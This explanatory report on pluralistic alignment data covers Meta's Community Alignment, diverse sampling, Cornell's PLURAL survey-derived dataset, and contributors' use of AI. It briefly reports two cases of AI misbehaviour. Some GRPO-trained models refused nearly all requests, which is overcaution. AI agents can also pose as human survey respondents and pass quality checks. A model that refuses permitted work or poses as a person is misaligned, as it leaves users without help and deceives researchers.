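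The 41% figure therefore probably overstates how poorly models serve people. But the problem doesn't disappear when the default choices are put back in. Scores then shift toward self-expression, but every country still has a sizeable group on the survival side, and people remain evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational values. The default was also much less popular in India than in the United States, so ordinary chatbot answers may suit Americans better in ways these two dimensions don't capture.

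### Why ordinary answers are so alike

Developers usually get candidate responses by asking one model the same question several times, or by asking several models once each. The researchers checked what contributors would see if one model answered the same question four times. They report that 60 to 80% of these sets contained no traditional answer or no survival answer. On average across models, traditional values appeared in only 15% of sets, slightly less than that range implies, and survival values appeared in 30%.

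GPT-4o answered the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times. Each answer began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind or what they were putting off. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, can change the wording of an answer without changing its attitude, and it did not reliably widen the range of values the answers expressed.

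Changing the language helped somewhat. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way as the English ones but less strongly, and some models' answers in Hindi were more traditional and survival-oriented. When asked in English to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model praised Wikipedia's inclusivity and its value for civic engagement. In Hindi, it emphasised free access and saving time.

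Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame preference training for much of the sameness. Such training includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version, and they argue that the usual form of this penalty makes the model overweight majority opinions. The DPO formula shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of contributors prefer a secular answer to a religious one, and the frozen copy of the model was equally likely to give either. The loss is lowest when

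$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{secular})}{\pi_\theta(\text{religious})} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ratio is about 58 to 1. If these are the only two answers, the model gives the one preferred by a 60% majority 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this point, but it moves the model in that direction. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts so that a developer can control variety separately, and their models expressed a wider range of views.

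Researchers still disagree about how alike models' answers are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known paper that had found models' open-ended writing to be very similar. That paper had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and any two answers to the same question will look similar by that standard. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison. Meta's study is less open to this objection because it compares the models' answers with what people chose. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably makes a model's answers more varied, and Meta's researchers used prompting to try to solve the problem.

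### Asking for four different answers

Community Alignment asks one model for all four answers at once, with the instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values." It calls this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely. The model can avoid repeating itself because the earlier answers are in its context, which they wouldn't be if it wrote each one separately.

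The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, even though the instruction doesn't specify any particular values. For the procrastinator, GPT-4o now offered a friendly chat in one answer and suggested five minutes of work in another. Still, 40% of sets had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival answer.

To test whether the wider choice improves training, the researchers took the opening messages from PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. They ignored the human ratings and had GPT-4o play a contributor who always prefers one kind of value. When the preference was for traditional values, for example, GPT-4o picked the most traditional answer in each set. Each set contained either ordinary answers from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, or diverse answers from Llama 3.3.

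The researchers tried to teach each preference to two Llama models in four ways. The simplest was to put ten examples of preferred answers in the prompt. The others were instruction tuning on the preferred answers, DPO, and GRPO, in which the model writes several answers and learns from how the judge scores them. The table shows how often GPT-4o found the larger model's new answers closer to the intended value than its original ones. A score of 50% means no change.

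| Value taught | Method | Ordinary answers, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Diverse answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Examples in the prompt | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Traditional | Instruction tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Traditional | DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Traditional | GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |
| Survival | Examples in the prompt | 43.3% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
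| Survival | Instruction tuning | 52.2% | 60.0% | 78.4% |
| Survival | DPO | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Survival | GRPO | 57.3% | 62.2% | 88.4% |

Across both models and all four values, diverse answers beat PRISM's in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was the smaller model with survival examples in its prompt. Gains were modest for secular-rational values, where the best result was 70%, perhaps because the models already express those values.

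Asking one model for variety therefore worked better than collecting answers from 21 models. With ordinary answers, some models that the team trained with GRPO to favor traditional or survival values began refusing requests, and some answered "no" to almost everything, until the researchers limited how much training could change them.

GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so any mistakes it made about values would affect both the choices and the scores. That doesn't undermine the finding that models learn little from ordinary answers, since they failed to learn even GPT-4o's own idea of a value. It is a bigger problem for the successes, because a model can get a high score by announcing a viewpoint. One model that the researchers steered toward secular-rational values began its answer on organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective".

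The main result fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that DPO needs paired answers with opposite stances. It is also compatible with the gains in PRISM-X, since a model could learn from PRISM's ratings which answers please people without learning much about religion or security.

### How Meta collected the dataset

Meta then used the method with real contributors to build Community Alignment. The February 2026 version contains 233,319 comparisons, in each of which one person chose among four answers. A developer can pair the chosen answer with each of the three rejected ones, which gives about 700,000 pairs for DPO. 66% of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and the rest are in English.

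A data-labelling company recruited 3,603 people in two rounds in 2025 and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Each conversation lasted two to four turns. Contributors started with either a prepared message or their own, and wrote all the later ones. They saw three diverse answers and Llama's default answer to the first message, then four diverse answers to each later one. The median contributor made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM.

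At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see whether people split evenly or one person disagreed with everyone else. PRISM's single ratings don't allow this. Contributors also explained 44% of their choices in words. One preferred an answer because it recognised that "each child develops at their own pace".

The company tested contributors' attention by occasionally showing them four answers, only one of which was relevant. The others might be a joke, a recipe or a text about booking a cruise. The company removed more than 350 people for failing this or other checks, including a check for explanations that appeared to be written by AI.

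Preference data can train a model to flatter if people keep picking the answer that agrees with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), an outside analysis, gives some reassurance that Community Alignment would not do this. In 3,144 English examples where the user had made a claim, the chosen answer was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 15.7%. It was the single most agreeable of the four answers in only 4.8% of cases.

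Meta wanted the contributors to match each country's users of generative AI, rather than its whole population, on age, gender, education and ethnicity. This proved difficult because some groups were less likely than others to finish the work after being invited. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. In India, 69% of contributors were men and 74% were under 35.

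The second recruitment round targeted the missing groups, and the researchers then selected subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. These contain 2,215 people: 775 in India, 575 in Brazil, 350 in the United States, 290 in Italy and 225 in France. Each group's share is within 10 percentage points of its target. The categories are broad. For example, the ethnicity categories in India are Indo-Aryan, Dravidian and other, and they don't cover religion or caste.

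The team couldn't balance the subsets by education. About three quarters of the Indian subset had finished a degree or other post-secondary course. Contributors also had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors needed to read the explanations. The researchers warn against treating the subsets as fully representative samples. This warning matters most for India, where people who know no English may differ from those who do in many ways besides language.

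### What the wider choice still leaves out

The researchers trained models on GPT-4o's choices among answers to PRISM's messages, not on the choices of their 3,603 contributors, so the published experiments don't show what a model learns from Community Alignment. The researchers say the best evidence for the method will come from later work with the dataset.

The prepared prompts also avoid many of the subjects on which values differ most. Llama wrote them under instructions that ruled out politics, human rights, physical health, and mental or emotional health. Applied strictly, those instructions would exclude the grieving user in the paper's own example. Contributors could raise such subjects in their own messages, and the guidelines invited them to discuss religion, family or politics. But the questions with ten or more judgments are mainly those Meta supplied, so the dataset provides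 less evidence of how people disagree over grief than over travel plans.

The researchers also chose the two dimensions, though the pilot gave participants some influence. They used the dimensions mainly to expose a failure, and two are enough for that, because a dataset that misses differences this broad probably misses finer ones. The success of diverse sampling is harder to generalise, because a method that brings out religious answers may not bring out different ideas about hospitality or how to address an elder. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that learned preferences must carry over to new answers, new prompts and a wider population. More varied candidate answers help mostly with the first of these.

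The candidates also come from a model, so they can only include views that the model has learned and can express. Meta's researchers argue that models have already learned about many values but don't show them by default. That is plausible for the difference between a religious and a secular condolence, but less so for local manners, since Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, got the question about Emily and the salt wrong. Four diverse answers to that question could all be mistaken. The risk is greater in low-resource languages, and Community Alignment includes none of them.

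A model asked for diverse values may also produce caricatures, like the divine mitochondria. A contributor who wants a practical answer that briefly mentions prayer then has to choose between an answer that preaches and one that leaves out religion entirely.

One remedy is to let people write the answer they want, as the pilot did. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft dataset of choices in story games, where software checks that the AI-written options differ and players can also suggest their own. Writing an answer takes more effort than choosing one, but it can record a preference for something no model would have offered.

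Even when the options are good, a person's choice may not reveal their values. Someone may pick Singapore over Berlin because they dislike nightlife, or because they had to pick something. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that answers in such tasks often don't represent a real preference, and that researchers should check this before combining or personalising preferences. Having ten people judge a prompt shows how much they disagree, but a developer would have to ask the same people again to find out whether each holds a stable view.

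*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) points out that rating scales and the way developers handle disagreement can also preserve or suppress minority values. Choosing one answer out of four doesn't show whether the contributor loved it or only disliked it least, which PRISM's sliders did record. If a developer pools everyone's choices and applies ordinary DPO, the 60% majority in the earlier calculation will still crowd out the rest. The developer could instead use the data to build personal or local models.

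Extending the dataset to a sixth country would mean recruiting, training and auditing hundreds more people. *PLURAL* avoids that work by having a model turn existing survey responses into preference data, though the survey respondents don't see the resulting answers.

Meta both commissioned the data and builds models, which raises a different concern. It picked the countries and the forbidden subjects, and its model generated the prepared prompts and every candidate response. Contributors were instructed to ignore what the company might value, and an external advisory group reviewed the plans. Meta also published the dataset, so outsiders can check the options for bias. But contributors had no say in which models would use their choices, or how. By Sloane and colleagues' standards, this is participation as work, though fairly well paid, and it gives a community much less control than Te Hiku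 Media's contributors have.

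## PLURAL: generating preference data from national values surveys

Survey organisations have already asked people in 92 countries and territories about their values, so a developer who wants value data may not need to commission any. In July 2026, a team of four at Cornell University released PLURAL, a preference dataset made from these survey answers. Three of the four had also worked on *Fluent but Foreign*, which found that Indian models leaned toward American opinion.

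A language model uses a person's survey responses to write a question that person might ask a chatbot, along with one answer they would probably like and one they would probably dislike. The data is therefore based on human opinions but contains no human-written text.

PLURAL is the strongest alternative to commissioned value data. It covers 20 countries, including Kyrgyzstan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, while Community Alignment covers five. Indian evaluators also judged that a model trained on PLURAL reflected their country's values better than one trained on Community Alignment.

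### Where the answers come from

The World Values Survey and the European Values Study both use national samples and share a core of questions. The Cornell team calls its source the Integrated Values Survey. Strictly, that name refers to a series going back to 1981, with 452 surveys in 115 countries and territories according to the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022*. But the team's figures of 156,658 respondents and 92 countries match the smaller joint file for 2017 to 2022, which the European Values Study's *New dataset versions* describes.

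Interviewers asked most of the questions face to face, although *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set* (Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues) also lists telephone, web and paper questionnaires. In-person interviewers can reach people whom an online platform can't. One published PLURAL example uses the answers of an Indian man over 60 who never finished primary school. He probably couldn't have joined Community Alignment, whose contributors needed some English. Most of the interviews also took place before ChatGPT appeared, so few respondents could have asked a chatbot what to answer.

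### From one survey answer to a training example

To select questions about how people ought to act, two researchers independently sorted 59 groups of survey questions into views of what is right (children should be obedient), views of how the world is (elections are rigged) and basic convictions (God exists). They agreed on about 80% of the groups. The team kept every group that either researcher had classed as views of what is right and added six more after discussion, for a total of 41.

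Running every respondent through the models would have cost too much, so the team drew 100 people from each country, matching the population on combinations of sex, age and education. In trial draws for all 92 countries, samples of 50 to 100 were enough for a close match. The team did not match on region, religion or ethnicity.

One of the team's published examples illustrates the two remaining stages of the work. The survey asks people whether they have joined an unofficial strike, might join one or never would. Judging by the finished example, a Brazilian woman in her fifties, who had a lower secondary education and lived in a mid-sized city, answered that she never would.

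In the first stage, a model receives the respondent's details, the survey question and her answer. It then writes five situations in which she might ask for advice, each with a preferred and a rejected position. In one of them, her coworkers plan an unofficial strike over safety at their factory. There have been two accidents this month, and she is afraid of losing her job. The preferred position is not to join the strike, and the rejected one is to join.

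In the second stage, a model receives the question and one of the positions, with instructions to argue convincingly for that position. The preferred answer warns her that employers can often fire unofficial strikers and suggests reporting the danger to a government safety agency. The rejected answer points out that management can't fire everyone and encourages her to take a stand.

The Cornell team told its model to take sides and not to sound neutral. DPO therefore trains on opposed answers, which Bhatia and colleagues found are rare in ordinary preference pairs.

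Five situations for each of 41 question groups and 100 people come to 20,500 examples per country, or 410,000 for all 20 countries. The team reports a total of about 500,000.

### What survives the conversion

To check whether the examples preserve national differences, the team trained a simple classifier to predict a respondent's country, using 100 people each from Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The classifier was correct 89.4% of the time on the original survey responses and 78.0% on the generated examples, compared with 20% for random guessing.

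Place names in the answers could have made this test too easy, so the team represented each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and subtracted the rejected answer's numbers from the preferred answer's. This removes most of what the two answers have in common. A dataset of national caricatures would also pass this test, perhaps with a higher score. But the team separately compared how much people within each country differed before and after the conversion from survey responses to preference data, and reports that this variation was also preserved.

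The next test was whether a model could learn from the examples. The team used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on roughly 18,000 pairs from each of the five countries. It then compared the models with GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership that scores 62 societies from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and loyalty to one's own group. Each model answered 100 questions per dimension, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers on the same scale. The error for a country is

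$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\left|\hat{\mu}_d - \mu_d^*\right|$$

where $\hat{\mu}_d$ is the model's average score on dimension $d$ and $\mu_d^*$ is the country's.

Training on PLURAL reduced the error in all five countries, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). For India, the error fell from 1.30 points to 0.94. Naming the user's country in the prompt reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%. The team also tried two Qwen models, only for Brazil, and training them on PLURAL reduced the error by 6% to 7%.

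GLOBE is independent of the values surveys, so the models weren't simply reproducing their training data. It is an imperfect measure, though, because it surveyed middle managers and its main results date from 2004.

Real survey answers reduced the error more than invented personas did. The team repeated both stages for India with characters from PersonaHub, a large collection of synthetic personas, in place of survey respondents. The resulting pairs reduced the error by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for an equal number of PLURAL pairs.

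The trained models still resembled one another far more than the countries do. On average, two countries differ by 0.494 points per dimension and two models by 0.089, or 18% as much. Instruction tuning on the preferred answers, instead of DPO, preserved up to 30% of the difference between countries. A model trained for Zimbabwe moves toward Zimbabwe's values but still gives much the same advice as one trained for Japan.

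### The comparison with Community Alignment

The team also recruited 68 human evaluators in India, 75 in Brazil and 33 in Japan, but found too few online panel members in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each evaluator read ten scenarios, such as whether to compete with coworkers for a senior post, each with two answers from unnamed models, and picked the answer more typical of values commonly held in their country. The table shows how often evaluators would be expected to pick the PLURAL model's answer, where 50% means no difference.

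| PLURAL model compared with | India | Brazil | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 72% | 58% (not significant) | 71% |
| Llama trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% (not significant) | not possible |

PLURAL therefore beat Community Alignment in India and roughly tied with it in Brazil. Community Alignment has no Japanese data to compare. The test against GLOBE gave similar results, with Community Alignment bringing a moderate improvement for India and none for Brazil. The amount of data can't explain PLURAL's advantage, since the Community Alignment models trained on 53,988 pairs for India and 32,648 for Brazil. The team used only the Community Alignment conversations that contributors had started in their own words, because Meta had encouraged contributors to raise things that mattered to them.

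The result is good evidence that PLURAL is better than Meta's dataset for moving a model toward a country's typical values, at least in India. We can't conclude from it that synthetic judgments are better than human ones, because Meta's contributors picked whichever answer they liked best, for any reason, whereas every PLURAL pair was designed to set one value against another.

Other reasons can easily outweigh values in general preferences. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, examined the written feedback from PRISM's conversations about values and controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of it cited agreement with the contributor's values as a reason for preferring an answer, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Separating the effect of the judgments' source from that of their subject would require showing PLURAL's pairs to people in each country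 and training a second model on their choices.

The question put to the evaluators also favors PLURAL, because they judged what was typical of their country, which Meta's contributors had never been asked to do. The Cornell team also asked evaluators which answer was closer to their own values, but considered the sample too small to use those replies. One Japanese evaluator explained that society values harmony, while they personally care more about individual expression.

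### Guesses and stereotypes

Yao and colleagues list PLURAL among the datasets that reflect a model's simulation rather than the judgments of a community's members. This description is only partly fair, since the model is told which side the respondent took. But the Brazilian woman never mentioned a factory or an accident. She may have been thinking of a strike over pay, and might feel differently about one that could save a coworker's life.

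In response, the team checked 50 random examples and found that 98% were faithful to the survey question and to the direction of the respondent's answer. This suggests that the model generally interpreted the survey correctly, although the sample is small and the team did the checking itself. The check can't show that respondents would agree with the advice.

Some evidence suggests that people's survey answers often might not predict their decisions in concrete situations. Yao and colleagues had more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore fill in values questionnaires, then rank the values that mattered to them in specific situations. A person's questionnaire predicted which of two values they would rank higher only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The questionnaire covers very general values, such as conformity and self-direction, so predicting from it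 is harder than predicting from PLURAL's survey questions. A model that turns a question about strikes into a story about a strike has less to guess. But there is still a gap between a general opinion and a decision, and PLURAL has no human data on the decision.

A respondent's reasons are harder to recover than their position. In Yao and colleagues' data, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, the first out of concern for accuracy and the second for public order. PLURAL's answers run to several paragraphs, and the model that writes them supplies nearly all of the argument. The Brazilian woman might reject strikes out of loyalty to her employer, but her example will train a model to argue from job security.

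Stereotypes can enter the data in the same way. The team checked for them by comparing the questions generated for people with similar backgrounds and values, and only 3.3% of the pairs were close matches. The model was evidently not repeating the same questions for every elderly Japanese man who values his family. It did get some local facts wrong, such as placing a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

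The human evaluation protects less against stereotyping than it seems to, because people may find a stereotyped answer typical. Yao and colleagues found that people's own values differ from the values they attribute to their community, and that models playing members of a community usually come closer to the attributed values. An Indian evaluator called one of the PLURAL model's suggestions, a WhatsApp group for planning a family reunion, "quintessentially Indian", but the suggestion may reflect local knowledge, a cliché or both.

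All the examples are in English, even those based on the Indian man who did not finish primary school, so PLURAL does not improve language coverage. The published tests are in English too, so it is unclear whether a model would show the same values when someone asks for advice in Hindi or Shona. Translating the examples would be inexpensive, but the translations would have the same faults as the machine-translated part of the Aya Collection.

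### Why not simulate the respondents too?

Models can write the examples, but so far the evidence is that they are worst at answering the survey for the people whose views are hardest to get. This weakens the case for replacing respondents with a model, even though doing so would save the cost of interviews and extend the method to places that no survey has covered.

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models predict how real World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries answered six questions, based on a profile of each person of about 60 words. The profiles included religion, trust in others and position on the two dimensions that Meta's researchers used. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had trained on other answers from the same survey, got 57.9% right. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%.

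That model's predictions were also far too uniform. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the real answers. The ratio was between 0.70 and 0.87 for the five Western countries, but 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.11 for Nigeria. The model predicted that all 1,544 respondents would say it is "never justifiable" for a man to beat his wife. Kenyans' real answers averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

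Some narrowing is unavoidable when a model gives its single best guess for each person. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser with the same profiles would keep about 0.31 on average. The model fell below that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so it was missing differences that the profiles could have revealed. In the model family Ziaei followed through training, the gap between Western and other countries was absent after pretraining and appeared with instruction tuning. These results rest on only six questions, and the gap was small or absent in a smaller Qwen model.

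Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger study of a single question. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere* asked four models to predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models made larger errors in poorer countries with less internet access, and across the whole sample they were less accurate than a simple regression. They also understated how much countries differ. After adjusting for income, health and similar traits, actual life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, while the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the United States.

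Models may rely more on the name of the country than on anything about the person. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used two small models to simulate respondents in 30 European countries. Adding the country's name to a basic profile raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from about zero to 0.52. Adding more about the person brought no consistent improvement, and the models could barely predict individuals' answers. Averaging the survey results of neighboring countries estimated national levels more accurately than either model did.

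Most of the models in these studies are small or more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. PLURAL avoids the problem at first because every example begins with a real person's answer, but the problem returns when DPO removes most of the differences between countries.

### National averages and fixed questions

A survey that compares countries has to ask much the same questions everywhere, so a community can't add the ones it cares about. PLURAL could teach a model how strongly Indians value obedience in children, but not that people should pass the salt with their right hand. When Yao and colleagues let people choose the situations that best revealed their culture's values, Singaporeans picked religion more often than the other groups did, and Chinese participants picked family.

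Survey answers also go out of date. The Cornell team's file contains answers from as early as 2017, and comparing them with GLOBE can't show whether they are out of date, because GLOBE is older still. The World Values Survey began its next round in January 2024, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*. The European Values Study started interviewing again in December 2025, according to its page *Survey 2026*. The team could run the same two stages on the new data without recruiting anyone.

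Relying on national averages is a more serious problem. The team trained one model per country and scored it against a single national profile. New Zealand is among the 20 countries, and a sample of 100 New Zealanders might include 15 Māori. If a model were trained on examples from all 100, the other 85 people would largely determine how it advises a Māori user on family duties. The team acknowledges that assuming every user holds the national average will stereotype people, but says that national averages are only one possible target and that PLURAL keeps each respondent's profile so others can train on smaller groups. But 15 people are too few to represent Māori, and the team would have to return to the full survey for more.

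The team also decided not to filter the values. If a respondent thought bribery justifiable, or that men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains well-argued advice reflecting that view. The team lets developers decide what to do with such examples. In the tests against GLOBE, the models' scores on gender equality barely moved, possibly because Llama's earlier safety training worked against the change.

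## When contributors use AI to write or answer

PLURAL discloses that a model wrote all of its examples. A project that commissions human writing can end up with AI-written text without knowing it, because a contributor can paste the question into a chatbot and submit the result. This matters most for data about a community's values. If someone hired to explain how Yoruba speakers greet an elder submits a chatbot's answer, the developer will train the next model on an earlier model's opinions, labeled as Yoruba.

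### How often contributors use AI

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues gave summarising tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They estimated that 30 to 40% of the workers used a language model, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026). In a follow-up, Veselovsky's team found that steps such as asking workers not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but didn't end it.

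People use AI even when a researcher wants to know what they think, not just for tasks like summarising that don't call for their own opinion. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), 34% of participants from Prolific, the website where PRISM found its contributors, said they had used AI for open-ended questions. Others may have done so without admitting it.

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen AI use in their data. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, perhaps because they recognise AI text better or because they have run more studies. These are percentages of researchers and don't measure what share of contributions involved AI. The survey probably attracted people who already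 worried about the problem. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey, which hadn't told them not to.

Some contributors may be AI agents. Westwood (2025), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reported that AI agents can complete online surveys by themselves and that AI-written answers can pass standard quality checks. A project that recruits strangers online could end up paying for answers from an AI agent posing as, for example, a Kenyan farmer.

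Contributors to Masakhane and Te Hiku Media probably use AI less than these figures suggest. They often join through people they know and want their language recorded properly, whereas an anonymous worker who is paid by the task earns more by finishing faster. AI use is a greater concern for PRISM and Community Alignment, which paid people to take part online.

### What AI help does to people's writing

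*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each participant wrote short pieces in English about a favorite food, a favorite public figure and a favorite festival or holiday, as well as an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, just over half saw suggestions from GPT-4o of up to ten words, which they could accept by pressing the tab key.

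AI supplied 53% of the characters in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans'. Both groups finished about a third faster than people writing without AI. To see whether the essays had become more alike, Agarwal and colleagues turned each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared Indian and American essays on the same topic. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average similarity rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it.

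The team also trained a simple classifier to tell which country a writer came from. It was right for 90.6% of the texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. On the emails about leave, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for about 55% of the AI-assisted emails, so those emails contained very few clues the classifier could use. Emails about leave rarely mention local food or festivals, so the drop suggests that the AI changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about.

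AI assistance moved Indians' essays toward Americans' unassisted writing more than it moved Americans' essays toward Indians', although both shifts were small. Similarity scores of this kind can be affected by text length, as the title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) indicates, but this is less of a concern here because the essays were of similar length in all four groups.

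Examples from the essays show this loss. An Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. One who used AI also mentioned lamps and fireworks, but the suggestions added "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" and a time of "happiness and warmth". Another writer working without AI explained how to make biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and what to serve with it, while one who used AI praised its "rich flavors and spices". A developer who commissions text about Diwali wants the details in the unaided essays, because a model can already produce the rest.

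The evidence that the suggestions changed people's choices is weaker. The model always suggested pizza or sushi first as a favorite food, and Christmas first as a festival. None of the 24 Indians writing alone chose sushi, but it appeared in three of the 36 essays Indians wrote with AI. The share of Indians choosing Christmas was nearly the same, at 12.5% without AI and 13.9% with it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the groups are too small for firm conclusions.

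AI doesn't always push people toward Western manners. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first alone and could start the other two from AI drafts, one direct and one indirect and apologetic. In one scenario, the writer needs leave at short notice for a friend's wedding. Missing the wedding is "truly not an option for me" in the direct draft, while the indirect one has repeated apologies and a humble request for permission.

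Sakai and colleagues counted signs of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies, per 100 words. Japanese participants used more of them than Americans when writing alone, but both groups moved toward the style of whatever draft they received. The shifts were largest among Japanese participants given direct drafts and Americans given indirect ones. The researchers deliberately picked drafts that differed sharply, so ordinary AI help may have a weaker effect. Still, people evidently don't edit a draft all the way back to their own style. An AI that already wrote in a community's style would change contributors' writing less, but that community would also have less need to commission data.

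Other researchers have found less evidence that AI makes writers sound alike. In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024), 103 Indian and American crowdworkers wrote comments on homophobic and Islamophobic threads, some with an AI that could rewrite their drafts. Participants mostly accepted the AI's changes because they felt the changes conveyed their points better without making their writing generic. The results may differ because these participants started from their own comments, while Agarwal and colleagues' participants saw suggestions mid-sentence.

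The rewritten comments were also more positive and less toxic. This shift would spoil a dataset meant to record how people respond when someone insults their religion, because the contributors would look calmer than they were.

These experiments measured wording, topics and tone rather than values. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which an opinionated model's suggestions shifted writers' own attitudes on social topics. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities toward a personal focus. If that effect is common, it could influence PRISM and Community Alignment even when nobody cheats, because their contributors talk to a model as part of the task.

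### Warnings, barriers and detectors

Most researchers who expect AI use begin by asking people to avoid it. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen AI use, 31 had taken precautions. Twenty-one had warned contributors, 19 had added attention checks, ten had disabled copy and paste, and six had used CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. All 31 still found AI use, though we can't tell how much more they would have found without precautions.

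A warning is free, but it relies on honesty and may give some people the idea of using AI. Gao and colleagues tested a different kind of message that suits projects that allow AI help. They had 149 Indians and Americans write two short pieces with AI suggestions. Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's "values", which were GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. Seeing the chart reduced the AI-written share of people's text by 20% on average. People also wrote more distinctive text, but only if the chart didn't compare the AI's values with their own. They still used the suggestions, so a chart can't replace a ban where a project needs purely human text.

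Technical barriers make cheating harder. A website can block pasting, show the question as an image, or accept only phones, where switching between apps is awkward. But a contributor can still photograph the screen and retype the chatbot's answer, and phones increasingly have AI assistants built in. Blocking pasting also hurts honest contributors who write their answers in another app because their internet connection is unreliable.

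A project can also record how people type. Someone composing an answer tends to pause, delete and start again, while pasted text appears all at once. Of the 44 researchers, 28 had become suspicious because someone finished unusually fast. But a careless person can be fast without AI, and anyone who slowly retypes a chatbot's answer will look fairly normal. Dictation software may also make a contributor's own words look pasted, because whole sentences can appear at once.

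Only five of the 44 had tried automated detectors. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that researchers can't yet reliably separate human answers from AI-assisted ones in this kind of data. Detectors do much worse when someone paraphrases the AI's text, or when the text differs from the text they were trained on. Text that a person and a model wrote together is even harder to classify. Detectors are likely to be weakest in low-resource languages, because developers need plenty of human and AI writing in a language to build and test one. In English, there is also a known risk that they will flag non-native writers' work as AI-generated.

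Researchers act on these signs even though they are uncertain. Of the 44 researchers, 17 rejected suspicious submissions, 17 blocked workers, seven withheld payment, and six kept the suspicious text in their data without marking it. A wrongful ban does more harm in a small project. In the AfriHate languages with only three labellers, it would remove about a third of the judgments.

Other speakers of the language can notice things that software can't, such as a description of a festival that nobody who had attended would write. The Aya Dataset relied heavily on them as reviewers. But a reviewer who is looking for bad answers may well approve a good one written by a chatbot, and Aya's raters tended to prefer longer answers, which chatbots easily produce. Reviewers can also use AI to do their own work.

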